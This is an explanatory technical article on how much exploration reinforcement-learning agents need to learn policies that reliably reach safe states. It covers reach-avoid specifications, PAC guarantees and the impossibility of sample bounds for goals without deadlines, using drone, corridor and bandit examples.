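# The exploration cost of learning policies that reliably reach safe states in reinforcement learning

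## What does it mean to learn a policy that reliably reaches a safe state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Most work in the field trains agents to collect as much numerical reward as they can. A smaller line of work has the simpler goal of training agents to end up in a safe state reliably. For example, an aircraft should land, and a car with a failing sensor should stop at the roadside. The agent has to learn how to get there by trial and error, which uses up time, money and sometimes equipment. How much it uses up (the exploration cost) depends heavily on what "reach" and "reliably" mean.

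### A drone that has to land

A drone is hovering above a landing pad. Its operators do not know how the air moves around the building or how this airframe responds to its motors, so the drone has to learn from flights. One customer asks only that it never crash, while another asks that it land on the pad.

The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, which is that the agent knows S, A and s₀ but not P.

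A real drone's state would include its position, velocity and battery charge. A toy version with invented numbers needs only three states: hovering, on the pad, and wrecked. The last two are permanent. While it hovers the drone has three actions:

- Hold keeps it hovering with certainty.
- Creep tries a slow approach, which lands the drone with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it hovering.
- Drop brings it straight down, landing with probability 0.95 and wrecking it with probability 0.05.

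A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far, including the number of steps taken. Fixing the policy determines a probability distribution over the drone's possible infinite runs.

### Reach, avoid, and both at once

Logicians write the two customers' demands with the operators F, for "eventually", and G, for "always". The reach requirement is F pad, which means that the drone is on the pad at some moment of the run. The avoid requirement is G ¬wreck, which means that the drone is never a wreck. A drone that always chooses hold meets the avoid requirement but never the reach requirement. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that robots can typically stay safe by remaining at rest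 forever.

In logic, a "safety property" is a requirement to avoid something, so "reach a safe state" is a *liveness* property. The formal distinction goes back to *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). A safety property forbids something bad, and any violation happens at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the run. A liveness property requires something good, which remains possible after any finite part of a run. A flight log can therefore prove that a drone violated G ¬wreck, but not that it will keep satisfying it. For F pad, a log can prove success but not failure, because even a drone that has hovered for six hours could still land.

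This definition does not carry over directly to machines, because Alpern and Schneider count any sequence of states as a possible continuation, including physically impossible ones. By their definition, a wrecked drone might still land, because "wreck, wreck, pad" is a valid sequence, although it has probability zero in the MDP. A wreck is a *trap*, a state from which the drone can no longer reach the target. The formula F pad does not specify which states are traps. That depends on P, the part of the MDP that the agent does not know.

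Together, the two demands form a reach-avoid requirement that the drone get to the pad without first entering a forbidden state. This is written ¬forbidden U pad, where U stands for "until". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they use "until" as their example of one that is neither purely safety nor purely liveness. In the toy model the avoid half adds nothing, because a wrecked drone can never reach the pad. It matters when the agent can enter a forbidden state and recover, as in the spacecraft-docking benchmark that Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) use in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. One craft must eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around another, and must never exceed a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. A craft can briefly exceed the limit and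 still dock, so docking alone does not show that it kept to the limit.

Definitions differ on how long the agent must avoid unsafe states. Mandal and colleagues require it to avoid them for all time. Hsu and colleagues require this only until the agent reaches the target, and so does *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Under the second definition, a drone that touches the pad and then slides off into a wall has succeeded. The weaker requirement is harmless if the agent can stay in the target, as a parked or switched-off machine can, which is a reason to choose such targets.

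Hsu and colleagues show why an agent cannot, in general, learn landing and crash avoidance separately and then combine the results. If the landing pad lies inside closed airspace, the drone can land or stay out of the airspace, but not both. There are also states from which the agent will eventually fail but can reach its target first. For example, a drone without enough charge to fly home may still reach its delivery point before it falls.

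### How reliable, and by when

The toy model is simple enough that the reliability of each policy can be worked out exactly.

| Policy | Never crashes | On the pad within 10 steps | On the pad eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always creep | 1 | 0.651 | 1 |
| Drop at once | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Creep for 9 steps, then drop | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

One common standard of reliability compares a policy with the best one achievable. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) defines a policy's value as its probability of reaching the target and J* as the best value any policy can attain. It calls a policy ε-optimal if its value is at least J* − ε. Because this standard is relative, a policy can meet it and still fail often. If a landing site is so windy that no policy lands more than 60% of the time, even the optimal policy fails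 on at least four flights in ten.

An operator who needs an absolute figure will set a threshold instead. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* requires the system to reach the target without touching the unsafe set with probability at least p from every starting state. With p = 0.97 and ten steps allowed, creeping and then dropping meets the threshold, but dropping at once does not. Sometimes no policy can meet the threshold. A November 2026 variant, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, maximises the probability of visiting the target while keeping the probability of visiting a forbidden state below a small threshold.

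The strictest of the usual standards is *almost-sure reachability*, which means reaching a safe state with probability one. Creeping meets it only if there is no deadline. This standard is slightly weaker than success on every run, because a run in which the approach fails forever is possible but has probability zero. The standard is also sensitive to very small risks. If each creep carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wreck, the drone would still land with a probability of about 0.99999, which is enough for nearly any threshold, but creeping would no longer be almost sure to succeed.

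These standards require different knowledge. Whether the agent can reach the target with probability one depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, as Palasamudram and colleagues note. Creeping would still land the drone with probability one if each attempt worked only one time in ten thousand. To find the highest achievable probability, or to check a threshold, the agent generally needs the transition probabilities too. Probability one would be the easier standard to learn if the agent knew exactly which transitions were possible, but an agent that learns from samples can miss a rare one for a very long time.

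A reach requirement with a deadline, such as "on the pad within ten steps", has the mark of a safety property, because once the tenth step passes without a landing, the failure is definite and irreparable. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a requirement that something good happen within a time bound has many characteristics of safety for this reason. A ten-step log is enough to show whether the drone succeeded or failed. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) poses a full-size version of the drone problem, in which an unmanned aerial vehicle must reach a desirable region within a given time while avoiding unsafe ones, under noise of unknown distribution.

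Deadlines also affect what kind of policy the agent needs. If the only aim is to reach the target eventually, some memoryless policy is always optimal in a finite MDP, a classical fact on which *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) relies. The best ten-step policy in the table, however, has to keep track of the steps left, because it creeps until its last chance and then drops. Limits on harm can have a similar effect. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* contains an example in which the best policy's reach probability exceeds that of every time-independent policy by an amount arbitrarily close to 1. In such a case, an algorithm that searches only among memoryless policies would return a nearly useless one, even after long exploration.

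### What a learner can promise

All of this concerns how good a policy is. A learning algorithm adds a second layer of chance, because the flights it happened to see may have been unrepresentative. The standard way to handle both is the PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After some bounded number N of samples the algorithm must output a policy π such that

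Pr[ J(π) ≥ J* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where J(π) is the probability that π meets the requirement. The two small numbers do different jobs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 training campaigns in a hundred should, on average, produce a drone whose landing probability is within one percentage point of the best possible. For the other five the guarantee is silent, and the resulting drones may be hopeless.

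The bound N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. In the strict form that Jothimurugan and colleagues give, it must not depend on the transition probabilities, so that the agent can tell when to stop without already knowing the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) calls an algorithm sample-efficient if N also grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The paper also proves that no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for "eventually" with no deadline and no further assumptions. A weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit, meaning that the value of the learned policy approaches J* with probability one as training goes on forever, but the user never learns when the drone has become good enough to fly.

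### How the agent gathers data, and what it pays

How hard it is to get a sample depends on the agent's access to the environment. Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), distinguishes several kinds of access. The least restrictive is a generative model, a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state the learner chooses. The drone's engineers can use one to find out what happens at two metres' height in a crosswind without flying there. With resets, the agent has to go through each run step by step but can return to a start state whenever it likes, as if a technician carried the drone back to the launch point and repaired it. In the hardest case, the agent gets one unbroken run. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (2017) studies an extreme form of this, in which the dynamics are entirely unknown at the start and all control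 design has to happen during the run.

Any algorithm that works with resets also works with a generative model, since the simulator can imitate the flights. For this reason, Yang and colleagues define reinforcement learning as a special case of planning with a generative model, and any impossibility proved for learning with a generative model also holds for learning with resets. The reverse does not follow. Traps hardly matter to a learner with a simulator, but they require a repair when the learner has resets and end learning when it has only a single run. In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of old flight records and cannot collect more. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if the records never cover some state that the best policy visits, the data alone cannot support a consistent improvement.

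Exploration cost can be measured in four ways. The most common measure is the number of environment steps, or calls to the simulator, and most theorems state their bounds in these terms. The second is lost reward, or *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent earned while learning than the best policy would have earned over the same period. The third is harmful events, such as wrecks, injuries and entries into closed airspace. The fourth is requests for help, as when a human pilot takes over. In an autonomous-helicopter project that Kakade describes, a pilot flew the helicopter by remote control to collect the training data. The pilot's skill let the researchers sample flight regimes that they could not have sampled otherwise.

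These measures can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Four hundred crashes in a simulator use some computing time. Steier objects to regret because it is an average, and a clinical trial cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges, even if the total regret is low. An algorithm that needs few steps may still cause many crashes, so a claim that a method explores "efficiently" means little until the reader knows which measure it refers to.

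An agent's performance during training is also separate from the reliability of the policy it learns. A PAC guarantee covers only the final policy, so an algorithm can satisfy it even after destroying three hundred drones in training. That may be acceptable where, in Kakade's terms, there is a learning period in which poor performance does no great harm, but an agent that learns while in use has to live with its early mistakes. Conversely, a drone that hovers throughout training avoids crashing but does not learn how to land.

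A good test record after training doesn't prove that a policy reliably reaches a safe state either. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) treats checking a finished policy as a separate problem, because runs can be arbitrarily long and success on the sampled runs cannot rule out one that never reaches the safe state. For example, a drone that lands safely with probability 0.9999 has about a 90% chance of completing a thousand test flights without a failure.

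## Why can a duty to reach safety need more exploration than a ban on unsafe actions?

The hovering drone can obey its ban without knowing anything about its other two actions. More generally, an agent never has to explore to obey a ban if it knows one permitted action and can keep repeating it. But an agent with a duty to reach safety has to search for a route unless it already knows one. The length of that search depends mostly on what happens after a wrong action and how much the agent remembers about it.

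### Six rooms with five doors each

A robot stands in the first of six rooms in a row. Each room has five identical doors. One leads to the next room or, from the sixth room, to a charging bay where the robot is safe. The other four lead through one-way passages back to the first room. The robot does not know where each door leads, but the doors never change, and it recognises rooms it has already visited. It can also stay where it is.

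Suppose a robot's owner has fitted alarms to some of the doors and forbids the robot to open those. The robot obeys by staying put, and never learns which doors have alarms. Now suppose the owner wants the robot to go to the charging bay.

If the robot remembers where each door led, it never opens a wrong door twice. Each wrong door in room k adds k steps, one to go through the door and k − 1 to walk back from the first room through doors it already knows. With four wrong doors per room, these add at most 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 84 steps. The six right doors take six more, so the robot arrives within 90 steps. On average, it tries two wrong doors per room and arrives after 48 steps.

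A robot that picks one of the five doors at random every time does far worse. Let Tₖ be the average number of steps it needs, starting in the first room, to get through k right doors in a row. It must first get through k − 1 of them and then open one more door, and four times in five that door sends it back to the beginning. So

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 1 + (4/5)Tₖ, which simplifies to Tₖ = 5(Tₖ₋₁ + 1).

With T₀ = 0, the averages are 5, 30, 155, 780, 3,905 and finally 19,530 steps. The gap widens in longer corridors. With ten rooms, the robot that remembers needs at most 230 steps, while the random one needs about 12.2 million on average. The maximum for the robot that remembers grows with the square of the number of rooms, and the random robot's average grows exponentially.

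If each wrong door leads into a cell that locks behind the robot, the wrong doors are traps. A single robot then has a 1 in 5⁶ = 15,625 chance of choosing all six right doors. Memory does not help it, because it discovers that a door is wrong only by going through it. An owner with a supply of robots could give each new one the notes of those before it. The robots would still take at most 90 steps in total, but up to 24 of them would be locked in cells before one reached the bay.

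Exploration theory often avoids this problem by assumption. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021), for example, gives the agent a reset action in every state because it might otherwise get stuck. The wrong doors in the original corridor also reset the agent.

### What the agent has to remember

*A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected and directed exploration. Undirected exploration picks actions at random, ignoring experience, while directed exploration uses what the agent has learned, for instance by counting how often it has tried each action. According to the survey, directed methods usually do better. This is true in the corridor for the robot that remembers where doors lead, but counting alone is not enough.

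*Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) analyses edge counting, a method that always takes the action it has tried least often in the current state. The paper applies it to "reset state spaces", where every state except the start has an action leading back to the start, as in the corridor. In the paper's example with n states, edge counting can need 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps, or 786,430 when n is 20. In the six-room corridor, it needs 19,530 steps if the right door comes last in every room, the same as the random robot's average. It keeps retrying wrong doors in the first room because it records how often it opened each door but not where the door led.

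The agent does not need a full map to avoid this. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, stores one number for each pair of state and action, as an estimate of the reward that will follow. In Koenig and Simmons (1993), *Exploration with and without a Map*, every number starts at zero and each action costs the agent one unit. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent sets

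Q(s, a) ← −1 + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. It always takes the action with the highest number. An untried door stands at zero and a tried one stands lower, so the agent prefers untried doors. Bad news about later rooms also reaches the numbers for earlier ones, one step at a time. The method reaches the target within a number of steps of order n³, provided that actions always have the same effect and every state can be reached from every other.

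The time an agent needs to reach a target can depend on small details of the set-up. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, found that unguided Q-learning could take exponential time. If the only reward comes at the target and all Q-values start at zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another until it first arrives, so it wanders. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in the task's representation or in the starting values makes the search tractable. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, the change in representation is to penalise the agent for each action.

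Planning with a map sometimes reduces the number of steps further. *Exploration with and without a Map* describes one family of environments in which, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while an agent that plans with a map of everything it has seen needs at most 3,974. But in other environments the paper constructs, each state has actions leading back to all the earlier states and only one leading forward. There, even the best possible learner may need (n³ − n)/6 steps for n states, or 166,650 for 100 states, if it can discover an action's effect only by trying it. A duty to reach safety can therefore require a lot of exploration, whereas a ban requires none when a permitted action is already known.

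An agent that remembers the way to a goal can also fail to reach it if it keeps acting at random along the way. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this on a chain of 40 states, with the start in the middle and the goal at the left end. Two of the actions, up and down, sent the agent back to the middle. A version of Q-learning with bonuses for unfamiliar actions took a long time to become consistent, because its occasional random actions kept undoing its progress. The paper's own method travels to a chosen state without deviating and only then tries something random. Similarly, in a long version of the corridor, a robot that knows the first 49 correct doors but picks a random door one time in ten would reach the fiftieth room on fewer than 2% of its attempts.

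### Why careless search often works anyway

The random robot does badly because the corridor sends it back to the start after each mistake. If each wrong door opened on a closet instead, and every door worked in both directions, the robot that remembers would need at most 54 steps. The random robot would take 9 steps on average to leave the first room, 19 to get from the second to the third, and ten more for each later room than for the one before, for a total of 204. It would then be slower by a factor of about four instead of more than two hundred.

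Koenig and Simmons call an environment Eulerian if each state has as many actions leading in as leading out, which two-way doors guarantee. They prove that even edge counting needs at most on the order of n³ steps in these environments. Gridworlds and sliding-tile puzzles, two common test problems for search methods, are typically Eulerian, so an inefficient method can seem efficient on them. But small setbacks can still make exploration slow. In the paper's "quicksand" environments, the agent can recover from any mistake in a single step, but more actions lead away from the goal than towards it. In an example with the parameter n set to 20, edge counting can take 2,097,091 steps.

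Modern agents that explore at random also succeed on many benchmarks. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied 155 benchmark environments, made unpredictable by a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. They scored each action by the return an agent could expect if it took that action and then behaved at random for the rest of the run. In more than half of the environments, always choosing the highest-scoring action gave at least 95% of the best possible return, so random behaviour there was informative enough to identify good actions.

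They summarise the difficulty of an environment in a number called the effective horizon, which is the smallest value over k of

k + log_A(1/Δₖ²).

Here A is the number of actions, k is roughly how many steps the agent looks ahead before assuming random behaviour, and Δₖ is the smallest difference in scores it must detect. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is often much shorter than the task. In experiments, the algorithm did as well as two popular deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN, in 85% of the environments that both solved. It never succeeded where both failed.

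The corridor has a long effective horizon. Suppose the robot has six steps and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bay. If it looks k doors ahead and then acts at random, the right door scores only 5^−(6−k) more than a wrong one. The formula becomes k + 2(6 − k) = 12 − k, which is smallest at k = 6, so the effective horizon is the full length of the corridor. A reward for each right door would shorten it, but designing that reward would more or less require knowing the route already.

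### What it costs to learn which actions are harmful

A ban on unsafe actions requires learning when the agent also has a task to do and doesn't know which actions are harmful. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent chooses among slot machines, or "arms". Pulling arm a causes damage with a fixed but unknown probability μₐ, and the arm counts as safe only if μₐ = 0. The paper's first algorithm, the Flawless Inspector, starts with a list of all the arms and removes an arm as soon as it causes damage. It never removes a safe arm, because safe arms never cause damage.

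The paper measures *exposure*, the number of pulls of unsafe arms, whether or not a particular pull does damage. An arm with damage rate μₐ takes 1/μₐ pulls on average to cause damage for the first time, after which the algorithm never pulls it again. The expected exposure is therefore at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe arms. For three unsafe arms with damage rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the limit is 2 + 10 + 50 = 62 pulls, which cause damage at most three times, once for each arm. This limit doesn't depend on the number of safe arms or the order in which the algorithm pulls the arms. The arm that does damage least often accounts for 50 of the 62 pulls, because it takes the longest on average to identify as unsafe.

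Finding all the unsafe arms takes more than 62 pulls because the algorithm also pulls safe arms. Suppose there are ten arms and it picks uniformly among those left on the list. While all three unsafe arms remain, it picks one of them with probability 3/10, and that pull causes damage with probability at least 0.02. The first discovery therefore takes at most 10/(3 × 0.02) ≈ 167 pulls on average. The second takes at most 225 and the third at most 400, for a total of at most about 792.

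A strict ban is easier to learn than a lenient one. If the owner tolerates arms that cause damage up to 10% of the time, one accident no longer proves that an arm is unsafe, and the agent has to gather statistics. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that keeps pulling an arm until the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the test must have at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding an arm with a damage rate of 5% or less. Their bound is then about 146 pulls for each unsafe arm, compared with at most ten under the zero-tolerance rule for arms with the same damage rates. The test gives no guarantee for arms with damage rates between 5% and 10%.

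At least when actions have random effects, a robot searching for a route can't rule out an action after one failure the way it can rule out an arm after one accident. The 90-step limit in the corridor depends on each door always doing the same thing. If the right door worked only one time in ten and otherwise sent the robot back to the first room, there would be about a 12% chance of it failing twenty times in a row. A robot that gave up on doors after a few failures could therefore rule out the only way forward.

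### Harm that comes later

In a Markov decision process, an action can be harmless at first and still make damage unavoidable later. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a *barrier learner*, which keeps a value B(s, a) for each pair of state and action. Every value starts at 0, meaning "not yet ruled out". The learner picks a pair at random from those it has not ruled out, observes the next state s′ and whether damage occurred (d = 1) or not (d = 0), and updates

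B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where the maximum again runs over the actions available in s′. Since log(0) is minus infinity, any damage rules out the pair permanently. So does arrival in a state whose every action the learner has already ruled out. Knowledge of danger thus moves backwards from the damage, one step at a time.

Imagine a one-way ramp of three rooms, with a pit at the bottom and five doors in each room that all lead downwards. A robot that enters the top room comes to no harm for the moment. The learner first has to rule out all five doors of the bottom room. Only then can it rule out the doors of the middle room, then those of the top room, and finally the door through which the robot got onto the ramp. Castellano and colleagues call the number of such layers the lag, L. They prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at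 most

(L + 1) × (|S||A| / p_min) × log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and p_min is a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, including the probability of damage. The logarithm should be to base 2. The proof replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N with log(N + 1), and with natural logarithms that is slightly too small. For 30 pairs, a lag of one and p_min = 0.02, the limit is about 14,900 samples. A lag of three doubles it. The learner causes damage at most once per pair, and so at most 30 times.

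This result requires few samples partly because the learner can sample any state-action pair it likes, as with the generative model described earlier. Suppose an action causes damage only if three unlikely events follow it, each with a probability of 0.02. A learner with a simulator can study each event separately, starting from the last, and needs about 50 samples for each one after it has learned about the later ones. An agent that has to take the action and see what happens will suffer the damage only once in 125,000 attempts on average. That agent has to find a rare sequence of events, much like an agent searching for six right doors.

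A simulator makes the corridor easy as well, because the learner could query where each door leads and would know all six right doors after at most 24 queries. A comparison between bans and duties is fair only if both learners have the same access to the environment. When the agent can reach a room only by walking there, the exploration needed to learn a duty increases more than the exploration needed to learn a ban.

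Castellano and colleagues also compare their bound with the data that a learner with a simulator needs to find a nearly reward-maximising policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the permitted shortfall. With 30 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 30 million, while |S||A| / p_min is 1,500 if p_min is 0.02. The advantage shrinks as the harms become rarer, and the two figures would be equal if p_min were one in a million.

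A strict ban, like almost-sure reachability, depends only on which events are possible. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) develop this point in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* for agents that may have at most a fixed number of accidents per run. Such an agent generally has to remember how many accidents it has had, so a memoryless policy isn't enough. Even so, the learner only has to see each possible transition once. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will do so if it samples each state-action pair (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ) times, where μ is a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. For six states, five actions, μ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 444 samples per pair.

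The barrier learner used far more data in its one experiment with a moving robot than in these small examples. The robot moved at constant speed in a square room with an obstacle in the middle, divided into 3,528 states with eight actions each. It learned the barrier over two million episodes, each starting from a random state and ending after 100 steps or a collision. The robot was then given a goal. Q-learning with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage examined. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in only 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000. The barrier clearly helped the robot reach the goal, but the comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn it.

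### Where the asymmetry breaks down

A ban takes little exploration to obey only if the agent knows something harmless that it can keep doing. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a particle climbs at a constant speed and can steer only sideways. It must reach a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. Because the particle cannot stop, it will eventually leave the area, so the ban becomes a duty to reach the target before then. A fixed-wing aircraft with limited fuel is in a similar position, unless its designers have supplied a fallback policy they already trust.

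An agent that learns by elimination also cannot tell when it has finished. The Flawless Inspector eventually finds every unsafe arm, but it doesn't know when it has found the last one. An arm with a damage rate of 0.02 has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 pulls without causing damage. If the rate could be as low as one in ten thousand, the agent needs about 30,000 harmless pulls for the same confidence, and if the rate has no lower limit, no number of pulls is enough. The bounds on total time therefore help in planning only if the agent knows p_min or a lower limit for it. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) notes that statistical guarantees for temporal-logic requirements in general also need some prior information about the system. Yang and colleagues prove that neither bans nor duties have PAC guarantees when they have no time limit. But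 an agent that obeys a ban by standing still avoids this problem, because it never has to learn which other actions are safe.

An agent that already knows the way needs little exploration to fulfil a duty to reach safety. A robot with a list of the six right doors reaches the charging bay in six steps. Whitehead studied learners with less complete help, either feedback from an outside critic or the chance to watch another agent at work, and found that they need time at most linear in the size of the state space. Under favourable conditions, the time depends only on the length of the best route, so adding more wrong doors would not slow the robot down.

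## Can any algorithm guarantee success after a fixed number of trials?

For a requirement like "eventually land", no algorithm can determine in advance how many trials will be enough if it knows only the environment's states and actions. This result of Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is part of a general theorem about goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), the language of the operators F, G and U.

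Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal has a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee if and only if the goal is *finitary*. A goal is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run meets the goal. "On the pad within ten steps" is finitary, with H = 10. "Eventually on the pad" and "never wrecked" are not, because a drone still hovering after H steps may later land or crash, however large H is.

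### Two mirror-image environments

The proof uses two very small environments. Suppose a hovering drone can approach its pad from the left or the right. In the first environment, each approach from the left lands the drone with probability p, and each approach from the right wrecks it with probability p. Otherwise the drone keeps hovering. The second environment swaps the outcomes of the two approaches. Landing and wrecking are both permanent.

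In either environment, a drone that always approaches from the good side lands with probability 1, however small p is. Every policy eventually ends the hovering, and the approach that lands the drone in one environment wrecks it in the other. Both sides end the hovering with the same probability, so any given sequence of approaches is equally likely in the two environments. A policy's landing probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1. For example, always approaching from the left gives 1 and 0, and tossing a coin each time gives 0.5 and 0.5. At least one of the two probabilities is always 0.5 or less, so no policy is ε-optimal in both environments if the tolerance ε is below 0.5.

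Suppose the learner takes N samples and the drone is still hovering after each of them. These data are equally likely in both environments, so the learner cannot use them to tell which environment it is in. A default rule such as "choose left" would be right in one environment and wrong in the other. Given these data, the learner's chance of producing a good policy is therefore at most 1/2 in at least one of the two environments.

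Uneventful data are also very likely when p is small. The probability that N samples include a landing or a wreck is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for p = one in a million and N = 10,000. For these values, the learner produces a good policy in one of the two environments with probability at most 50.5%, hardly better than guessing.

To keep the probability of failure at or below δ in both environments, the learner needs

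N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, this means at least 22 samples if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The minimum is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

A PAC bound cannot depend on p, and the drone always has three states and two actions, so for a given ε and δ the bound would have to be a single number of samples that works for every p. Any such number is too small if p is small enough. If p is one in a trillion, for example, a billion samples have only a 0.1% chance of including a landing or a wreck. This argument rules out every finite bound, including those that are not polynomial.

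### Why a simulator does not help

A simulator saved the robot in the corridor with one-way doors a lot of walking, but it does not help the drone, which is already in the only state worth sampling. Querying the simulator about the pad or the wreck reveals nothing, since both are permanent in both environments. Querying it about the hovering state produces a landing or a wreck with probability p, exactly as a real flight does. If p is one in a million, a thousand simulators running ten queries each have only a 1% chance of producing an informative result. More computing power does not help either, because the proof already allows the learner unlimited computation on its samples. Engineers who could read p and the good side from the simulator's code would avoid the problem, because they would then know the model and would not need to learn it from samples.

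Adding a hold action, which always keeps the drone hovering, makes the ban easy again, but the drone still cannot guarantee that it will learn the duty to land. The landing probabilities in the two environments now add up to at most 1, because a drone that holds forever lands in neither. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The drone has to know beforehand that hold is harmless, because samples cannot prove it. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example. An agent must stay in a good state forever, and has two actions that keep it there with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is slightly less, only the first action works, because repeating the second will eventually fail with probability 1. No fixed number of trials is always enough to distinguish a probability of 1 from one just below it.

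Littman and colleagues contrast this with ordinary discounted rewards, where an agent that plans with a sufficiently accurate model is sure to do nearly as well as possible. For "stay in the good state forever", the model must be perfectly accurate. If p₁ is really 0.999999 but the agent estimates it as 1, the agent will predict that it can stay in the good state forever, although it is certain to fail eventually.

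### From landing to every goal without a deadline

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary goal by finding a pattern like hovering, which a run could repeat forever with one verdict or leave after any number of repetitions and end with the opposite verdict. Hovering forever fails the goal "eventually land", but a drone that hovers for a million steps can still land and succeed. For "never wrecked", hovering forever succeeds, but the drone can still crash after a million steps and fail. More complicated goals also have such patterns. If a patrol drone has to visit its base infinitely often, it fails by staying away forever, but after any absence it can still succeed by returning and remaining at the base.

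Given such a pattern, Yang and colleagues build a new pair of environments in which the agent repeats the pattern. At the end of each round in the first environment, one action has probability p of leading to a continuation that meets the goal, and the other has probability p of leading to one that does not. The second environment swaps the two actions. Each policy then meets the goal exactly as often as it would land the drone, so the same minimum number of samples applies.

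To prove that every non-finitary goal has such a pattern, they translate the goal into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run. The automaton accepts or rejects the run based on which states it visits infinitely often, so each cycle of states counts as accepting or rejecting. If no accepting cycle leads to a rejecting one, then every run that enters an accepting cycle is accepted, and the goal amounts to "something eventually happens". If no rejecting cycle leads to an accepting one, then every run that enters a rejecting cycle is rejected, and the goal amounts to "something never happens". A goal of both kinds is finitary, so a non-finitary goal must have a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one, or the reverse. The cycle at the start of that path is the required pattern.

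In a follow-up paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that a PAC guarantee exists for an objective whenever any two runs that agree for long enough must receive nearly the same score. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. "Eventually land" fails it, because two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

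### Why a deadline restores the guarantee

For the other half of the theorem, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary goal into a reward of 1 for meeting the goal within H steps, then apply a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The number of samples it needs includes terms that grow with the third and fourth powers of H, so a distant deadline can require many samples, but the number is always finite and does not depend on p.

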